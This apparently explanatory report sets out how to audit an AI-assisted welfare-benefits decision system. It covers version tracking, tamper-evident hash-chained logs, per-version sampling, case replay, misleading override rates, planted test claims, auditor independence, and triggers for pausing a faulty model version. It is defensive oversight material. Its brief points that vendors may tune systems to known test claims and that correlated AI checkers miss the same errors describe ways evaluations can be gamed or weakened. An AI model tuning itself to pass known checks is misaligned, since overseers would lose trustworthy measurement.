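The vendor has announced three versions. The weekly tests suggest a fourth, because the recommendations shifted in September although the model's name stayed the same. The vendor will neither confirm nor deny a change, but the auditor treats the periods before and after the shift as separate versions. Separating them unnecessarily would mean some extra reading, whereas combining two different versions could hide a fault.

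| Version | In use | Evidence | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 January–30 April | Vendor's release note | 40,000 |
| B | 1 May–7 September | Vendor's release note | 42,000 |
| B or C | 8–14 September | Shift between two weekly tests | 2,000 |
| C | 15 September–12 December | Weekly tests only | 30,000 |
| D | 13–31 December | Vendor's notice of a new model | 6,000 |

The agency's own changes to thresholds, instructions and screens belong on the same timeline. In this example it made none.

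### Linking each decision to a version

A decision's date doesn't always show which version the caseworker was reviewing. Suppose version C recommended refusing a claim on 12 December and a caseworker confirmed the refusal on 15 December, by which time version D was in use. An auditor who sorted decisions by date would attribute this one to D. Each decision's record therefore has to identify the version that produced the recommendation.

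| Field | What to store | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | Model name requested, model name returned, and release of the casework software | Group decisions by version and spot a redirect |
| Instructions | The full text sent with the claim, and the settings | Replay the case |
| Inputs | The exact text the model received, and a list of the claimant's documents | Find a page that a filter dropped |
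| Output | The complete summary and recommendation | Check it against the documents, even after the model is gone |
| What the reviewer saw | The screen as displayed, and which documents the caseworker opened | Judge whether the error was visible |
| Time spent | When the caseworker opened and decided the case | Find decisions too quick for real review |
| Action | Confirmed, changed or sent back, by whom and under what authority | Calculate override rates |
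| Reason | The caseworker's own words | Judge the quality of the review |

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a similar record for work done by AI agents. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, a software company, and they describe a design without reporting results from its use. Their log has separate fields for the model requested and the model used, so an auditor could spot a redirect. Those fields and the list of human reviewers are optional, so a benefits agency would need to make them compulsory.

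*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI in software security, suggests also recording the reviewer's own judgement before the machine's recommendation appears. An auditor could then see how often the recommendation changed a caseworker's mind. Because caseworkers would first have to assess the claim without help, the agency might require this for only a random one in 20 claims.

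The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises Australian agencies to record the decision-maker's reasoning on matters of discretion, and to start the audit trail with the legal authority for the decision. Recording the legal authority would have helped in the aged-care case, where the software included an override that assessors had no authority to use.

Australia also has a detailed standard for version control, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025). Under its *Statement 7*, version control should let staff identify the state of a system when it was used for a decision. Agencies must manage versions of the model, its data and its training settings, except for third-party software products, which the standard leaves to "existing controls". They must also capture the information used to generate a decision for all AI products, including third-party tools.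 An agency that buys its system must therefore keep the information behind each decision, but may not have to keep the old versions.

Recording version information in audit logs is only a recommendation. "End-to-end auditability" is a requirement and seems hard to achieve without version numbers. But the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4* lists recording the system version as something auditability "may include", so an agency could plausibly claim to meet every required criterion with logs that don't distinguish C from D.

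### What chained hashes can prove

The auditor also needs to know whether anyone has altered the records. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. If a single character changes, the code changes completely, and in practice nobody can construct a different text with the same code. In a chained log, each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(entry 2 + h₁)

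h₃ = H(entry 3 + h₂)

Suppose entry 2 records that a caseworker confirmed a refusal after 40 seconds, and a manager later changes the time to ten minutes. When the auditor recalculates h₂, the result no longer matches the stored code. Git, the most widely used version-control software, relies on the same principle. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, points out that Git identifies every saved change by a hash.

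A manager who controls the whole log could recalculate h₂ and every hash after it. The agency therefore sends the latest hash to the audit office each evening. A rewritten log would no longer produce the hash the audit office holds.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have altered it unnoticed. A system's own account of what it did gets 0, and an ordinary log controlled by the provider gets 1. A signed, chained log with an outside witness gets 2, because later changes are visible. A record must come from a protected environment that can prove which software produced it, or from a verifiable calculation, to get 3.

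None of this shows that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. If a caseworker opens a file, goes to lunch and then confirms the refusal without reading the file, the log will show 45 minutes of review, and the chain will preserve that figure. Kainan and Hershman likewise point out that digital signatures don't prove that a record's claims are true or that it includes every relevant fact.

Entries can also be missing. The auditor can detect an entry removed from the middle of a chain, but a decision that nobody logged leaves no gap. The auditor therefore compares the number of log entries with the number of decision letters in the agency's mailing system.

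An intact record may also cover only part of what it seems to cover. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded web pages and had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read them only partly. For 74 of these, the recording had stopped exactly at the software's size limit. A hash of such a recording is valid but covers only the beginning of the page. In a benefits agency, the same fault could cut off a claimant's 40-page medical file at page 20. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to show whether the reading was complete, which cases it was drawn from, and what was left out and why.

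### Sampling by version

The auditor can't read 120,000 files. Suppose 10% of decisions made with version D were wrong, compared with 2% of the rest, though nobody knows it yet. That makes 600 wrong decisions among D's 6,000 and 2,280 among the other 114,000. The overall error rate is 2,880 / 120,000 = 2.4%, which would pass a limit of 3%.

A random sample of 400 files would include about 20 from D. The chance that all 20 are correct is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Finding no errors in those 20 files would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. A typical sample would contain two errors from D and about eight from the other versions, but an auditor who calculated only the overall rate would miss D's higher error rate.

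With 100 files from D, the chance of finding no errors falls to 0.9¹⁰⁰, which is below 0.01%.

The auditor therefore draws 100 files from each of the four versions and 50 from the uncertain week in September. In its audit toolkit *Human review*, the UK regulator, the ICO, asks organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. The auditor writes these down before opening any files.

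Someone still has to determine which decisions were wrong. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report by the US standards agency NIST, lists the lack of reliable correct answers among the barriers to monitoring AI in use. In this example, two experienced caseworkers from another office decide each claim again without seeing the recommendation or the original decision, and a third settles disagreements.

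They find ten wrong decisions in D's 100 files, two in each of the other groups of 100, and one in the group of 50. That is 17 errors in 450 files, or 3.8%, but this figure overstates the overall rate because D makes up 22% of the sample but only 5% of the year's decisions. Weighted by share of the year's decisions, the rate is (0.95 × 2%) + (0.05 × 10%) = 2.4%.

The estimates are rough. Ten errors in 100 files are compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 18%, and two errors in 100 with a rate between 0.2% and 7%. The auditor can be confident that D was worse than A, B and C combined, which had seven errors in 350 files, but cannot rank those three.

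A fixed sampling percentage also makes little sense when versions change irregularly. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, a trade opinion piece, argues that events such as a material model change should automatically trigger more review.

### Replaying the wrong decisions

The auditor next reruns the cases to try to find out why the decisions were wrong. The auditor cannot use A, which the vendor has retired, or B, because requests for B now go to C. The auditor can use D, which is still in use, and C, assuming it has not changed since September, as the weekly tests indicate. Because a model can give different answers to the same case, the auditor runs each case 20 times.

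Nine of D's ten wrong decisions involve claimants who had received a lump sum of overdue wages or benefits. D repeats the wrong recommendation in nearly every run. When the auditor removes the lump sum from the text, the recommendation changes to approval. D seems to treat a single payment as monthly income.

The agency can use this to find other people with the same problem. Its database contains 900 claims that include a lump sum and were decided with D. Rechecking them at half an hour each would take 450 hours, compared with 3,000 hours for all 6,000 claims.

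An agency running written rules should also be able to run earlier versions of them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises that automated systems have this ability where the agency must make backdated decisions.

### Why a steady override rate proves little

The agency's managers had seen no warning signs, because caseworkers overrode 3% of recommendations all year. The reread files show how that could happen.

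| Per 100 files | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 5 | 13 |
| Wrong recommendations that caseworkers corrected | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong decisions that reached claimants | 2 | 10 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |

The override rate depends on three things:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of those that caseworkers correct, and f is the share of right recommendations that they change. In the sample, f was zero. The formula gives 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% for C and 0.13 × 0.23, also about 3%, for D. Careful review of a good model and inattentive review of a worse one can produce the same override rate, so a manager who knows only that rate can't work out e, c and f.

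*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. An operator who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not really reviewing. But a high override rate doesn't prove good review either, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with a close reading of individual cases. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) adds that an organisation should check afterwards whether its reviewers could change outcomes.

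In the sample, caseworkers corrected 23% of D's wrong recommendations, but with only 13 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 54%. To learn how well caseworkers detect wrong recommendations, the auditor needs more of them and can plant some.

### Planting errors and repeating the test

Airports have used planted tests for years. Many project images of bombs, guns or knives onto X-rays of real baggage to improve and assess screeners' detection, and many countries require this, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The images sometimes look unrealistic, which may make the practice less effective.

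The auditor prepares 120 fictional claims and mixes them into two weeks of normal work, so each of the 40 caseworkers receives three. In one claim, the recommendation is wrong in a way that was common in earlier versions. In another, it is wrong in a way typical of D, and in the third, it is correct. The agency ran a similar test on C in October, with familiar errors and correct recommendations.

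| | Version C, October | Version D, January | Version D, February, after a warning to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar errors caught, of 40 | 25 | 24 | 25 |
| Errors typical of D caught, of 40 | Not tested | 7 | 26 |
| Correct recommendations wrongly changed, of 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the auditor had reused only the October claims, D would have passed, with 24 errors caught instead of 25. The caseworkers were as alert as before but had not learned to question how the system handled lump sums. A test after an update therefore needs a fixed part, for comparison with earlier versions, and a new part based on the current version's mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also calls for new measurements whenever a model, vendor or custom training changes.

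Good planted errors are hard to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers by inserting 100 errors into psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that the reviewers found them too easily to make a useful test. Better ones often involved deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a key measure was calculated. A benefits agency could likewise leave the letter explaining a lump sum out of the summary but keep it in the original file. Only caseworkers who opened the file would catch the error.

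Planted errors measure only what reviewers miss. The audit also includes 40 correct recommendations to measure unnecessary changes, because a caseworker who overrode everything would get a perfect score on the other 80.

The proportion of errors also matters. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people detect a smaller share of targets when targets are rare, for example when 2% of images contain one instead of 50%. A training session in which half the claims are wrong would therefore probably overstate how well caseworkers catch errors at their desks. In the auditor's test, planted errors make up less than 2% of two weeks' work.

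Where the test claims enter the system also matters. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns the oversight of AI agents doing research, proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that neither automated monitors nor human staff catch. A benefits agency could do the same by submitting test claims through its normal application form, which would also show whether a filter or sorting rule had kept them from reaching a caseworker.

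In such a test, the agency must not attach a wrong recommendation to a real person's claim, because a caseworker who missed it would harm that person. Invented claimants can be easy to recognise, for example if their tax numbers don't exist, so the agency can adapt old claims by changing the names and other identifying details. It can then block the software from sending letters or payments for them. The tests also take about 60 hours in this case, which would otherwise go to people waiting for decisions.

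Staff should know that the audit uses test claims, but not which claims are fictional. Three test claims are too few to judge whether one caseworker is competent, so the auditor reports results only for the group. Using the results for discipline would be unfair and would encourage caseworkers to look for the fictional claims. Test claims must stay secret and change regularly, or staff will share them and vendors may tune their systems to them.

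The ICO's toolkit suggests a related "mystery shopping" exercise, in which reviewers who disagree with the AI receive deliberately misleading information. This could show whether they stand by a sound judgement under pressure, but it is more deceptive than a planted error, and staff may reasonably resent it.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends testing automated systems after every modification and using scenarios with known outcomes, but this advice is about the software. Australia's technical standard comes closer to testing people because, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's list of criteria, it requires agencies to "monitor human-machine collaboration". Planted claims would be one way to do this.

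### Who checks the auditor

An auditor's conclusions are unreliable if the agency or vendor can influence them. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three scales: who controls the auditor, whether any AI the auditor uses shares components with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three is the overall grade.

In this example, the national audit office appoints and pays the auditor, who has a legal right to the records, so the auditor gets a 3 for control. The witnessed log gets a 2 if its entries are signed. But suppose the auditor saves time by having a language model check all 6,000 of D's files for errors. If that model were also D, running on the same vendor's system, it would probably misread the same lump sums. The auditor would get a 0 for shared components, and therefore a 0 overall.

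Adding more AI checkers helps less than it might seem if they tend to miss the same errors. The number of independent opinions that n checkers provide is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, which implies that ρ was about 0.44. At ρ = 0.5, even a thousand checkers would be worth no more than two. This is a good reason to have people decide the sampled claims afresh, although people can also find the same cases difficult.

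Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that a grade of 1 on one scale may not represent the same weakness as a 1 on another. They designed the scheme for AI agents that act with little supervision, and consider a conventional audit sufficient for a system that only scores applications for a human. A high grade doesn't show that the auditor asked the right questions. But their provisional minimum of 2 on every scale for high-risk systems seems reasonable for a benefits agency, and an ordinary vendor log would fall short of it. They also insist that a named person, never an AI system, sign the audit opinion.

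### Cost and privacy

Reading the 450 files takes about 675 hours if two people each spend 45 minutes on every file, and a round of planted claims takes another 60 hours. The total is a little over 1% of the caseworkers' annual hours, not counting test preparation. Rao and colleagues found that cost, the shortage of qualified staff and the pace of vendors' releases discourage monitoring. A small agency might not manage a full audit for each version, but it could read 100 files after a major update and fewer after a minor one.

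Storage is a small burden by comparison. At two megabytes per decision, including an image of the screen, the year's records would take up 240 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

Privacy is a more serious objection. These logs contain medical letters, bank statements and family details, and they record how long each caseworker spends on each task. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked how anyone could review system logs without invading users' privacy, and Rao and colleagues note that laws may prevent organisations from sharing logs that contain personal data.

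The agency can reduce the risk by keeping documents in its case files and storing only their location and hash in the log. When the legal retention period ends, the agency can delete a document without breaking the chain, though nobody can then check what the document contained. Someone could work out a short fact, such as a date of birth, by hashing every possible value until one matches, so the software should add a secret random number to short facts before hashing them.

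The agency can record which documents the software displayed to caseworkers, rather than film their screens, and can report their times by office and version. The auditor may still need an individual caseworker's record when a claimant challenges a decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman suggests that the audit trail should record who has viewed confidential documents, which would discourage staff from looking up neighbours or watching colleagues.

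### When to pause or return to the old version

The auditor tells the agency about D in January without waiting for the final report. At 2,300 decisions a week, D leads to about 180 more wrong decisions each week than C did. The vendor will keep C available until the end of March.

Going back to C is justified because the agency has evidence that C was better and that caseworkers knew its errors. Going back would be a poor choice if the vendor had introduced D to fix a security hole, or if nobody had tested C. It is still necessary after the February test because, if caseworkers caught D's real errors at the rate they caught the planted ones, about 4.5% of decisions would still be wrong, more than twice C's rate. The agency should stay on C until the vendor corrects D.

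If C becomes unavailable first, the agency can pause the system for claims that include a lump sum and have caseworkers decide them without a recommendation. These are about 15% of claims, or 345 a week. If the sample is typical, this would avoid about nine in ten of D's errors. Stopping the system altogether would avoid all of them, but if the office could decide only 1,600 claims a week by hand, 700 more people would be left waiting each week.

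A full pause makes sense when the agency can't tell which claims are affected, or when it can't undo the harm. The agency can repay a missed benefit with interest, but it may not be able to return a home the claimant has lost. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats reversibility as the most important criterion for how much a machine may do alone, and the same reasoning applies to deciding when to stop one.

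The agency should set the trigger for a pause before an update arrives. It could have two people decide the first 100 claims afresh and pause if six or more of the original decisions were wrong. If the new version were as good as the old one, with 2% wrong decisions, this rule would cause a false alarm less than 2% of the time. If 10% were wrong, it would cause a pause about 94% of the time. The rule would probably have stopped D before Christmas.

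An agency that pauses a system also needs another way to make decisions. The ICO suggests a fallback to a partly or fully manual process, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman says that trained officers should be able to make and explain decisions by hand when a system fails. Australia's technical standard recommends, but does not require, a way to return to the last stable version. An agency whose staff have lost the skills to decide cases by hand may have to keep using a system it knows is faulty.

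### What the report can and cannot establish

The auditor reports on each version separately, because the evidence differs.

| Version | Replay possible? | Caseworkers tested? | What the auditor can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | About 2% of sampled decisions were wrong. Nobody can now measure how well caseworkers detected this version's errors. |
| B | No | No | The same as for A. |
| C | Probably | Yes, in October | About 2% were wrong, and caseworkers caught 25 of 40 planted errors. The vendor has not confirmed that C was a separate version. |
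| D | Yes | Yes, in January | About 10% were wrong, and caseworkers missed most errors involving lump sums. |

The auditor can estimate an error rate for the 2,000 decisions in the uncertain week but can't say which version produced the recommendations. The times in the log show how long files were open, and the auditor shouldn't describe them as time spent reading. The January test shows what caseworkers could do after using D for a month, and they may have done worse in D's first week.

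The report should give the likely number of people harmed as a range. For D the range is roughly 300 to 1,050, with a best estimate of 600, and the auditor has identified only ten of them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to plan for large-scale errors before they launch a system. Options include suspending the effect of decisions, remaking them one by one and waiving debts. This agency can start with the 900 claims that include a lump sum, which should contain about 540 of the 600 errors. The other 60 or so errors have different causes, and the agency will find them only if the people affected appeal or somebody rereads the remaining 5,100 files.
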